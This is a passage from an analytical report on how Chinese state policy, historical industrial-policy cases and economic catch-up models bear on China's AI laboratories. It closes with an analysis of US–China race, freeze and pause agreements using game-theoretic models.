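Private firms are less keen on having the government as their own investor. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) ran a field experiment in China's venture capital and private equity industry, surveying both the firms that manage funds and the investors that supply the capital. According to a 2022 draft, the 1,000 surveys covered people who together managed nearly $1 trillion. Each participant rated hypothetical partners with different characteristics, so the researchers could estimate how much government ties mattered compared with other features.

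The average fund management firm would give up nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid government-linked capital, according to *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre. The best-performing private firms disliked such capital most, while government-owned firms didn't mind it. Firms objected less to money from local government than to money from provincial or central government. Managers mainly feared that officials would interfere in their decisions for political reasons.

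These results are compatible with the finding that private funds follow the state into AI companies, because a fund could sensibly want shares in a state-backed company without wanting to take the state's money itself. The shares are a politically favoured investment, while taking state money gives officials a say in how the fund is run.

The experiment concerns fund managers, so it doesn't directly measure what AI laboratories want, but DeepSeek's long refusal of outside capital fits the pattern. If the strongest laboratories can find other investors, state funds will tend to back weaker laboratories, which would limit how much the funds can speed up frontier AI development.

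### Subsidies and computing vouchers

Direct subsidies have a poor record among China's larger companies. In *Picking Winners?* (2023), the economists Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren studied companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018. They measured total factor productivity, or how much a company produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Less productive companies tended to receive more subsidies, and companies that received more had slower productivity growth afterwards. Even subsidies for research or new equipment were not linked to higher productivity.

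Most of these companies did not make AI, and subsidies often have purposes other than raising productivity. Officials may support a struggling factory to save jobs, for example, and its poor results afterward would make the subsidy look harmful. Research can also take years to produce results, or benefit other companies. The study is good evidence that Chinese officials cannot reliably pick the most productive firms, but weaker evidence about what a research grant would do for an AI laboratory.

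*Full Stack*, a 2025 report from the American research institute RAND, describes how China's current AI policy supports everything from chips and data centres to finished applications. One of the main programmes, the national AI fund that invested in DeepSeek, started in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That is roughly 6 per cent of what the 13 listed companies in Rhodium's count expect to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

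Cities also help companies pay for computing power. Under a scheme announced for 2025, Shenzhen offered up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers, with a limit of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for each company that rents computing power to train a model. That would cover a quarter of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for the final training run of V3. Vouchers could substantially help a small start-up or university spin-off, but they would hardly affect a company that spends billions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some provinces also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

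It is too early to know whether the newer programmes work better than the old ones. An essay in The Wire China argues that critics who point to corruption and waste in the state chip funds that came before the national AI fund overlook a recent change in Chinese policy, which it calls "platform state capitalism". Even if the policy has changed, the AI fund has been investing for less than two years, too short a time to judge its returns.

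### Competition between provinces

Competition between China's local governments may help to explain why the country has so many AI companies. John Rapley (2025), an academic, describes how this could work in an essay for the online magazine UnHerd. Provincial governments steer resources to local firms to meet their growth targets. Many firms then enter the same industry and fight for customers across the country, and the survivors are very competitive. His example is the car industry, where more than 100 Chinese companies compete and China has become the world's largest producer.

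The argument depends partly on whether officials benefit from local growth. In 2005 Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted if their economies had grown quickly. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu challenged this in 2012, finding that connections helped officials rise in the Communist Party's Central Committee but that growth did not. Whatever their reasons, officials clearly compete to set up investment funds. Beraja and colleagues name this rivalry as one cause of the boom between 2013 and 2018, when local governments created an average of 238 funds a year.

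Local knowledge also seems to help. Companies backed by a government fund from their own region later produced more software than companies with government backers from elsewhere, although the two groups started out looking similar. Private funds that invested locally had the same advantage, perhaps to a greater degree. The benefit therefore seems to come from being nearby, and there is no sign that local officials use it better than private investors do.

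Government funds are also more evenly distributed across China than private funds, most of which are based in the richer coastal provinces. This helps entrepreneurs in poorer regions, but most of the leading language-model laboratories are in four cities with plenty of private capital. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou, Tencent is in Shenzhen, MiniMax and StepFun are in Shanghai, and Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Baidu are in Beijing. iFlytek, in the inland city of Hefei, is one of the few well-known developers elsewhere. Competition between rich cities may have helped the laboratories, but if all the provinces had been competing, the laboratories would probably be more spread out.

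Some of the newest competitors owe more to profitable parent companies than to local officials. Gul cites Xiaomi, the maker of phones and many other products, and the food-delivery company Meituan. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips and released it in June 2026. By the end of that month, it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. Gul argues that China has so many developers that the failure of one or two wouldn't remove it from the frontier.

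Local competition can also lead to waste. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that developers had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in China during 2023 and 2024, and that, according to Chinese media, up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was idle. Many of the new centres were far from customers or had equipment unsuited to what companies wanted to run. Leading laboratories were short of chips at the same time. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

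The car industry is therefore an imperfect guide to AI. A hundred car makers can each build a factory and find out which designs sell, but if a hundred laboratories each have 1 per cent of the chips, they can test many small ideas and none has enough compute to train a frontier model. Competition between provinces is more likely to produce strong companies in robotics and AI applications, where new firms need much less compute.

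### Military demand

China's armed forces buy AI from private companies as well as from state-owned weapons makers. In 2025 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and public research institutes won the most contracts. But of the 338 organisations that won more than one, nearly three quarters were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership.

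These records show that a Chinese company can work for the military without belonging to the state. They leave out secret purchases and don't establish whether military money improves civilian models. The US Defense Department has similar arrangements with OpenAI, Google and others, so military demand isn't unique to China's system.

*Pathways to Technological Hegemony* concludes that government investment and military integration were the most decisive factors in putting the United States and China ahead in AI. The study, by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, appeared in the Brazilian journal Revista de Estudos Internacionais. Inkstick's *Why the US and China are Leading the AI Race* explains its method, qualitative comparative analysis. The researchers gave each country a yes or no on five conditions: regulatory policy, government investment, a dynamic private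 sector, military integration and dependence on foreign chips. They then looked for the conditions that successful countries have in common.

Two countries are far too few to support this conclusion. Five yes-or-no conditions have 32 possible combinations, and two countries can cover at most two of them. Both countries also count as successes, so the comparison can't show whether less successful countries have the same features. Russia's government has promoted AI for both civilian and military use without producing a frontier model. If the researchers had included Russia and scored it yes on both conditions, the combination would no longer have been enough for success.

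The result also depends on how the researchers scored the private sector. In a comparison of two successful countries, a condition can look unnecessary only if one of them lacks it. The researchers must therefore have scored one country, presumably China, as lacking a dynamic private sector. Yet private companies run most of China's leading laboratories. If the researchers had scored both countries as having a dynamic private sector, the same method would have found it as necessary as government spending.

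The researchers partly credit state coordination for how quickly Chinese models caught up, noting that the American lead in Arena ratings fell from about 9 per cent in early 2024 to under 2 per cent a year later. Percentages of Arena ratings are a flawed measure, and DeepSeek made much of that progress with a hedge fund's money. The study shows that both governments spend heavily on AI and use it in defence, but it does not show that this spending improved their countries' laboratories.

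### Content rules

Chinese developers face political controls on the output of their public products. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, describes how these rules have expanded since March 2022, when the internet regulator began requiring large platforms to register details of their recommendation algorithms. Similar rules now cover generative AI, and a major update can lead to another security review.

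A 2024 technical standard requires developers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of questions from a list of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent from a list of sensitive questions that it should answer. Meeting both limits takes care, because a model that refused every political question would fail the second test.

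The rules apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can do research and train a model before it asks for approval, so the rules probably delay releases more than they delay research. The regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025, which suggests the process is burdensome but manageable. It may be harder for small companies than for Alibaba or Tencent, which already employ many people to check content.

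### The campaign against technology companies

The government imposed larger costs between 2020 and 2022, when it acted against many of the private companies that would later fund Chinese AI. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) the following April. In July 2021 they removed the ride-hailing company Didi's app from Chinese app stores, days after its shares began trading in New York.

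Alibaba could afford its fine, which was about 4 per cent of its 2019 domestic revenue. Investors' loss of confidence was much more expensive. Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, although rising interest rates and the threat of American delistings also contributed. A company with a lower share price can raise less money for data centres and has less to offer engineers who receive part of their pay in shares.

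The campaign was ending just as OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It may have left Chinese companies less prepared for the race that followed, and could be one reason they took 14 months to match GPT-4. No study separates the campaign's effect from that of American chip controls, which began in October 2022. The government has since become much friendlier to these companies. In February 2025 Xi met entrepreneurs including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng.

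### Travel limits and private investment

China's success in AI has brought new travel restrictions. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Such limits may protect secrets and keep talented people in China, but they make it harder to learn from foreign colleagues and could discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home. There is no reliable count of the people affected.

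Private venture capital has also weakened. The Financial Times, citing the data company IT Juzi, reported in 2024 that the number of start-ups founded in China had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The true fall was probably smaller, because databases often don't list companies until several years after they are founded. A slow economy, American limits on investment in China and the campaign against technology companies gave investors reasons to leave.

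State funds can replace some of the missing money, but the field experiment suggests that the best fund managers would prefer other sources. The state has also made it harder for investors to sell their stakes. Since the Manus order, every investor in a Chinese AI start-up has had to consider that a foreign buyer might not be able to keep the company. Established laboratories can still raise billions, as DeepSeek has shown, so the damage is likely to fall mainly on companies too young to have a working model.

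## When state direction speeds catch-up and when it slows it

Economists have long argued that state direction helps a country that is far behind and hinders one that is close to the leader. A country that is far behind can see what it has to build and mainly needs to invest heavily. Near the frontier, nobody knows which idea will work next, so progress depends more on how quickly a country drops bad ideas and weak firms. Past technology projects only partly support this argument, because governments have also succeeded at the frontier when they set a narrow goal and funded several methods at once.

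### Gerschenkron's latecomers

The argument goes back to a 1951 essay by Alexander Gerschenkron, a Russian-born economic historian at Harvard (Fishlow 2003, *Review of Gerschenkron 1962*). Gerschenkron compared how European countries industrialised. British factory owners could start small and expand using their profits. German firms started later, needed larger plants and got much of their capital from big banks. Russia had little private capital and few banks, so in the 1890s the state taxed the peasants, built railways and placed the orders that kept steelworks busy. The further behind a country was, the more centralised and coercive its substitute for private capital tended to be. Gerschenkron also thought the need for state direction would pass, and that Russian banks were already taking over from the state before 1914.

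Later research supports the Russian part of this account. *Financing late industrialisation* (Suesse and Grigoriadis, 2025) uses data on individual factories and their distance from branches of the Russian Empire's State Bank. It finds that better access to public banking led to faster growth in revenue, mechanisation and labour productivity, and that public credit mattered more where commercial banks were scarce. The German part has held up less well. The economic historian John Munro argues that Gerschenkron's influence led scholars to exaggerate the role of investment banks.

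If public money helps most where private money is missing, it should do less for DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have raised billions from private investors, than for a chip factory that few investors want to fund.

### A model of distance to the frontier

*Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) turned the idea into a mathematical model. In the model, firms improve their technology by adopting what exists at the world frontier and by inventing their own. Choosing the right managers and firms matters more for invention than for adoption. A country that is far behind therefore does well with an "investment-based" strategy, which keeps existing firms and managers in place and invests as much as possible. Closer to the frontier, it does better with an "innovation-based" strategy, which invests less, relies on younger firms and replaces weak managers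 sooner.

A simplified version of the model needs only one equation. Next year's technology in the follower country is η times the frontier's present level plus γ times the follower's own level. The frontier meanwhile grows at a rate g. Dividing by the frontier's new level gives

a' = (η + γa)/(1 + g)

Here a is the follower's technology level this year as a share of the frontier, and a' is its share next year. (In Gan's diffusion equation, a stood for the follower's own research.) The number η measures imitation and γ measures innovation. The follower's technology grows by a factor of η/a + γ, so imitation contributes most when a is small.

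The following numbers are invented. Suppose the frontier grows by 10 per cent a year, so g is 0.1. A state-directed follower has η = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, which makes it good at copying and poor at inventing. A market follower has η = 0.3 and γ = 0.8. If both start the year at half the frontier's level, the state-directed follower ends it at 0.68 of the frontier's level and the market follower at 0.64. If both start at 0.8, they end at 0.82 and 0.85. They do equally well if they start at a = 0.67, where 0.5 + 0.5a equals 0.3 + 0.8a.

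Each follower eventually settles where a' equals a, which is at η/(1 + g − γ). This is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, for the state-directed follower and 0.3/0.3, or 1, for the market follower. In the table, both start at 0.30, and a third country uses the state-directed follower's numbers for two years and then switches to the market follower's.

| Year | State-directed | Market | State-directed, then market |
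|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The state-directed country is ahead of the market one for four years, so anyone who judged the two systems by those years would choose the wrong one for the long run. The third country does best, but only because its government gives up a policy that has worked well so far.

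Such a switch is politically difficult. The 2006 paper finds that poor countries may abandon the investment-based strategy too soon, which can justify subsidies or limits on competition, but these policies also make a country more likely to get stuck with the strategy and never reach the frontier. An earlier version (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2002) adds that firms which profit from the old policies can bribe politicians to keep them. China's rule that state-funded data centres must use Chinese chips could create a similar problem without bribery. The rule helps chipmakers learn, but they will want to keep it even if it starts to slow the laboratories.

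A more recent model gives a reason not to read too much into a stable gap. In Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, every follower eventually grows as fast as the frontier, whatever its institutions. If it grew more slowly it would fall behind until copying became easy enough to speed it up again. Institutions affect only its long-run position, q*, as a share of the frontier:

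q* = (θβπ / (Γ(ρ + g_W)))^(1/ε)

θ is firms' ability to absorb foreign technology, β is the probability that they keep their profits, π is the profit from a new product, and Γ is the cost of adopting one. g_W is the frontier's growth rate, ρ is people's impatience, and ε is how much easier copying gets as a country falls behind. If ε is 1 and firms expect to lose a fifth of their profits to expropriation or corruption, the country settles at a level a fifth lower than it otherwise would, but its long-run growth rate is the same. The model would therefore predict a steady lag, like the Chinese laboratories' lag of about seven months, for almost any follower, well governed or not.

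The frontier's speed also affects which system does better. In the invented example, the market follower settles higher only if the frontier grows by less than 25 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, the state-directed follower settles at 0.63 and the market follower at 0.60, because both are so far behind that copying matters more than inventing. AI has advanced very fast, so this result could weaken the usual case for markets. But a fast-moving frontier may also make copying harder, which the example leaves out.

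### A fixed target and a moving one

The Soviet atomic bomb is the clearest success of state-directed catch-up. In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his secret-police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Weeks earlier, the CIA had judged mid-1953 the most likely date.

The Soviet leaders knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how to make one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, had passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design, which they tested in 1951, but Beria, who ran the project, wanted the design that had already worked. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved one to two years. The Soviets also didn't need to match the latest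 American weapons. A bomb as good as the American one of 1945 was enough to end the American monopoly in 1949, whereas an AI model that only matches a rival's four-year-old model is worth very little.

Soviet computing tried to catch up with technology that kept advancing, and it did much worse. IBM announced its System/360, a family of compatible computers, in 1964, and the Soviet Union decided to copy it, though the date of the decision is uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences leaked the decision around 1964, while the official history starts with an agreement between the Soviet Union and five allies in December 1969. A history on computer-museum.ru describes a preparatory report from 1966 that cited the IBM machines as a good example.

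Soviet planners expected copying to save time and money, partly because the new computers, known as Ryad, could run existing IBM programs. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* found the project at least three years behind schedule, with large-scale production still several years away. IBM had brought out a successor, the System/370, in 1970, and the planners then began a second series modeled on it.

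In another report, the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind in general-purpose computers by the mid-1970s and expected the lag to grow. Soviet engineers had adopted IBM's architecture, so they had to keep their machines compatible with it and wait for IBM's next design before copying it. In 1985 the CIA still judged the United States to be years ahead in minicomputers, mainframes and high-performance peripherals (the equipment attached to a computer), and saw little prospect of the Soviet Union catching up.

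Copying may not have been a mistake. Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, judged the machines backward by Western and Japanese standards but still considerably important, both technologically and economically. The bloc built more than 15,000 of them. Western export controls also held back Soviet computing, and original Soviet designs might have lagged too, because the factories had trouble making reliable parts.

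Some of the causes had more to do with dictatorship than with planning. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) lists disputes within and between ministries, which can happen under any government, but also officials' fear that people would use computers against the regime. Officials therefore restricted access to computers, so few people learnt to use them well.

### Two Japanese projects

Japan was a democracy with private companies and an unusually active industry ministry, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), so its record shows what state direction can do without authoritarian rule. From 1976 to 1980, MITI organised a research consortium of five firms (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba). It cost about 70 billion yen, of which the government paid roughly 40 per cent. About 100 researchers in a joint laboratory worked on problems all five companies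 shared, such as printing finer patterns on silicon. The companies then designed their own chips and competed to sell them.

By 1986 Japanese companies were selling more chips worldwide than American ones. The consortium deserves only part of the credit, because its members also spent heavily on their own research. But MITI had chosen a suitable problem, because chipmakers knew that the next generation of memory chips would hold about four times as much data, and they knew roughly what a factory would need to make them. The US government responded in 1987 by starting to pay about half the costs of Sematech, a consortium of 14 American chip companies that had lost ground to Japan.

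MITI's Fifth Generation computer project ran from 1982 to 1992, cost about 54 billion yen and aimed to lead the world in AI. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. They built special machines that worked, with many processors running in parallel, but ordinary computers improved faster. The project never produced the machines it had promised, which were supposed to reason and converse.

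Both projects had the same political system and the same ministry, so the nature of the target more likely explains their different results. The comparison is imperfect because AI was a much harder problem than memory chips. The market didn't solve that problem at the time either. American companies that sold specialized AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s, though no single failure did the United States much harm.

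Public money can help at the frontier, and the Fifth Generation does not show otherwise. University researchers, many of them with government grants, did much of the early work on neural networks, the approach behind today's AI. The governments that gave those grants funded many small projects without knowing which would succeed, while MITI chose one approach and built an entire programme around it.

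### A democracy that directed the frontier

The Manhattan Project shows that state direction can work for leaders as well as followers. The US government had no other country's bomb to copy when it took control of atomic bomb research in 1942. It spent about $2 billion and tested a bomb in July 1945, before any other country was close.

Its managers dealt with uncertainty by paying for rival methods. Nobody knew the best way to separate the type of uranium a bomb needs, so the government built plants for three processes, as well as reactors to make plutonium. Private companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran several of the plants. When tests in 1944 showed that the planned plutonium bomb wouldn't work, Los Alamos dropped the design and reorganised to work on another.

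The project therefore had some of the selection that markets provide in the 2006 model. Its goal was also easy to define, since a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and its wartime budget could cover failures. A government could similarly direct AI research toward one particular capability, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software. Directing a search for better general models seems harder, because researchers disagree about both the goal and the method.

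### China's electric cars

Electric cars are the best recent case for Chinese industrial policy. The government made them a research priority in 2001, when foreign companies were decades ahead in petrol engines. It began subsidising them in pilot cities in 2009 and soon extended the support to private buyers. For several years it also favoured domestic battery makers by leaving their South Korean competitors off a list of approved suppliers. Scott Kennedy of CSIS puts total support from 2009 to 2023 at about $231 billion. In 2025 the Chinese company BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

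A state-directed follower in the invented example would have settled at 83 per cent of the frontier, but China passed the leader. One explanation is that the Chinese government changed its policy, like the third country in the table. It allowed Tesla to open a wholly owned factory in Shanghai in 2019, abolished the battery list the same year and ended the national purchase subsidy in 2022. BYD and the battery maker CATL are also private companies that had to compete hard at home.

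Another explanation is that the technology changed. Experience with petrol engines is of little use in making batteries, so the old leaders lost much of their advantage. Economists call this leapfrogging, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention it in their 2026 survey, although their model does not allow for it. To leapfrog in AI, Chinese laboratories would probably need a method that depends much less on the most advanced chips.

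### Weaknesses in the argument

People choose cases like these knowing how they ended, and can easily label a target fixed or moving afterwards. If the Fifth Generation had succeeded, historians might now praise MITI for picking such a clear goal. The usual lists also leave out awkward cases. France, a democracy, launched its Plan Calcul in 1966 to build a national computer industry, and within ten years had merged the main company it created with one that was partly American-owned.

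Studies that compare many industries avoid this problem, but they disagree. Richard Beason and David Weinstein examined Japanese industrial policy from 1955 to 1990 and found that most support went to slow-growing industries, with no sign that it raised productivity. Nathan Lane studied South Korea's heavy-industry drive from 1973 to 1979, under a military-backed dictatorship. He found that the targeted industries grew faster than the rest of manufacturing and kept their advantage after the programme ended. Japan was well behind the United States for much of the period studied, and South Korea was further behind during its drive, so both should have benefited if being behind were all that mattered.

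The labels in the invented example are also questionable. The 2006 paper compares two strategies for firms and managers, and neither is specific to one type of government. A private conglomerate can protect its old managers, and a state fund can invest in start-ups. Calling the first set of numbers "state-directed" assumes that governments are worse at dropping failures. The Chinese subsidy studies partly support that assumption, but most of the companies in them don't make AI.

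In the model, markets do better near the frontier because they are better at choosing people and firms. That advantage may matter less if AI systems end up doing most of the research, since progress could then depend more on how many of them a laboratory can run, and therefore on its compute. If automation gave both systems in the example the same γ, the state-directed follower, with its higher η, would do better at every distance, and the crossover at 0.67 would disappear. But a country with fewer chips could run fewer automated researchers, which would lower its γ whatever its institutions were. Someone would also still have to decide which research directions deserved the compute, and a system that chose badly could waste much of it.

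### What the model predicts for Chinese AI

It is unclear whether Chinese laboratories are above or below the crossover at 0.67. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, its score on Epoch AI's index was 97 per cent of the best American score, which would put it well above the crossover. But on a measure that doubles every six months, a follower six months behind is at 0.5, which is below it. The equation needs a scale with a meaningful zero, and nobody has one for AI capability. The 0.67 is also invented, so the model can predict only the direction of change.

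If Chinese laboratories are close enough to the frontier for innovation to matter most, heavier state direction should harm them more than it would have a few years ago. The best Chinese models should also come from laboratories that choose their own research and can quickly abandon a failed approach, and so far most of them have. The state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence started early but has fallen behind private laboratories. This fits the prediction, although better pay and more chips at private companies could explain it equally well.

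Patient state funding should help China more in chip-making than in models, because its chip factories are years behind and the machines they lack already exist in the Netherlands. The risk is that foreign technology will keep improving while China catches up, as happened to the Soviet computer makers. China could therefore gain from state direction in chips while losing from it in models.

Any of three results would contradict the model. The first is that a laboratory whose research agenda was set by the government produces the world's best general AI model and stays ahead for a year or more. The second is that Chinese companies catch up while the state takes more control of what they work on. The third is that, among Chinese laboratories with similar amounts of compute, those under the closest state direction improve fastest.

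A lasting lag would count in the model's favour only if Chinese laboratories had the same access to chips and money as American ones.

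## Whether the leading country gains from an agreement

A country that leads in AI gains from a joint halt if its rival would otherwise have caught up, and loses if its lead would otherwise have grown. This assumes that the leader cares only about its lead. If continued development could end in a catastrophe for both countries, the leader may gain even from an agreement that shrinks its lead. Much depends on the terms, since some agreements preserve a lead and others remove it.

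### What different agreements do to the lead

Under a freeze, each side stops at its current capability, so the gap stays. Under a common ceiling, both sides may advance to one agreed level. If that is the leader's present level, the leader has to stop at once while the follower catches up. With a higher ceiling, the leader could keep advancing and would reach the ceiling first, but it would lose its lead once the follower got there too.

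If both sides slow down by the same proportion, the gap keeps changing in the same direction, only more slowly, unless the follower can go on borrowing. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, the leader is 10 points ahead and 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from borrowing. If both sides halved their own research but the follower could borrow as easily as before, the gap would shrink towards 5 points. A leader negotiating a slowdown would therefore want it to cover distillation as well as research.

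In an exchange of incident reports, each government would tell the other about serious accidents, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers. This wouldn't limit development and would hardly change the lead, although a detailed report could reveal what an unreleased model can do.

### How the answer depends on relative speed

Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones in late 2026. The table shows what the American lead would be a year later under different agreements. The figures in brackets are the gain or loss compared with no agreement. The lead is in months of progress at the leader's usual pace, because the calendar lag would keep growing even if both sides stopped making progress.

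| | If the leader would pull away | If the lead would stay the same | If the follower would close in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 12 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| Freeze in place | 7 (−5) | 7 (0) | 7 (+4) |
| Equal slowdown to half speed | 9.5 (−2.5) | 7 (0) | 5 (+2) |
| Common ceiling at the leader's level | 0 (−12) | 0 (−7) | 0 (−3) |
| Exchange of incident reports | 12 (0) | 7 (0) | 3 (0) |

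The slowdown row assumes that borrowing slows too, and the ceiling row assumes that the follower can catch up within a year.

Under a freeze, the leader loses five months if it would otherwise have pulled away and gains four if the follower would otherwise have closed in. If those were the only two possibilities, the leader would lose on average whenever it saw more than a 44 per cent chance of pulling away. A leader that expects its rival to catch up therefore has more reason to sign than one that is confident in its own system. The leader always loses something under a common ceiling, but it loses less if its lead was about to disappear anyway.

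The follower's interests are the opposite of the leader's. If both governments cared only about the lead and agreed about who was faster, one of them would refuse any freeze that changed the outcome. Both could want a freeze if each feared that the other was faster. If each was confident that it was faster, neither would want a freeze, because each would expect to do better by carrying on.

The evidence doesn't clearly support any one column. On Epoch AI's index, the American lead either grew slightly or stayed the same over the year to mid-July 2026, depending on the starting date. The November rule on rented chips could now widen the lead. If the US government expects the rule to work, it has a reason to wait before agreeing to a freeze, though it could also offer to relax the rule in return for Chinese limits.

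### What the lead is worth

The table leaves out the risk of catastrophe, and reducing that risk could make an agreement worthwhile for both sides. A government that would give up its whole seven-month lead to remove a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe values each percentage point of risk reduction at 1.4 months of lead. It would accept a freeze that shortened its lead by five months if the freeze reduced the risk by about 3.6 points or more. The follower can make the same calculation, and both can gain because making one side safer does not require making the other less safe.

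A one-year freeze reduces the risk through what the two countries do with the time, such as finding ways to test whether a model will stay under control. If they resumed the same race with the same methods afterward, they would mostly have postponed the danger.

The table also gives every month of lead the same value, but a lead of months may make very little difference. If the follower gets each new capability half a year later, the leader has only half a year to turn it into a lasting advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and this did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. A short lead would matter much more if AI systems took over AI research. A country that automated its research seven months before its rival might then increase its lead rapidly, and those months could matter more than years of lead before that point.

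### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how rivalry affects safety when several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level, s, runs from 0 to 1 and equals the chance of avoiding disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − E, where E is enmity. When E is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

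Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − E). The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the follower to take the risk, which is where the two values are equal:

s = Δ/E

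If the lead (Δ) is larger than the enmity (E), the leader can be completely safe. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader sets its safety at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces that chance to 60 per cent.

A large lead therefore makes the race safer in this model, because the leader can be careful and still win. That is an argument against a common ceiling that might later collapse. If the follower draws level under the ceiling and the race then resumes, Δ is zero and both teams give up all their safety. If a freeze collapsed, the leader would still have its old margin. But these percentages apply to an extreme case, in which giving up safety always increases speed and the first team to finish decides everything.

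In the model, the danger also generally grows as teams learn more about each other's skill. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead has less reason to take a precisely calculated risk. Governments could share safety methods without this effect, but exchanging detailed information about capabilities might make a close race more dangerous.

### When a state would choose to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) starts from this model but lets each state choose only whether to race or pause. The winner is the first to build superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly all economically relevant work. A state that pauses works with maximum safety and can still win. A state that races works faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

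Four variables determine what the states do. Δ is again the leader's advantage. W is how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 for no advantage to 1 for winner takes all. C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Armstrong and his co-authors never made a disaster worse than losing to a hated rival, but here C can be much larger than 1. The last variable, σ, measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

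P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

If only one state races, the racer gains a speed advantage worth (1 − 0.85)/σ in the exponent.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes. The table shows the values of C that produce each one, calculated from their formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. When both sides make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning the race is 50 per cent in the first column of figures, 73 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third.

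| Outcome | What the two states do | No lead | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 2.8 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause if each trusts the other to, otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Never | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 4.3 | Above 3.6 |

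An agreement can make the most difference in the Trust outcome, because both states prefer a joint pause and mainly need to know that the other will keep to it. It makes less difference in Safe Harmony, where each would pause anyway, and in Preemption, where at least one side would break an unenforced agreement even if it expected the other to comply.

Subversion is the most awkward outcome for the leader. The next table gives both states' payoffs when the lead is 0.2 and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2).

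| Choice | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0% |
| Leader pauses, follower races | 0.51 | 0.21 | 6% |
| Leader races, follower pauses | 0.53 | −0.26 | 15% |
| Both race | 0.45 | −0.20 | 15% |

The follower does better by racing, whether or not the leader pauses. The leader knows this and still pauses, because its payoff is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 in a full race. Pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than half but lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88 per cent to 62. The leader would gain a great deal if the follower also paused, but the follower would lose. The follower therefore has no reason to sign a freeze unless it gets something in return or believes the leader will otherwise race.

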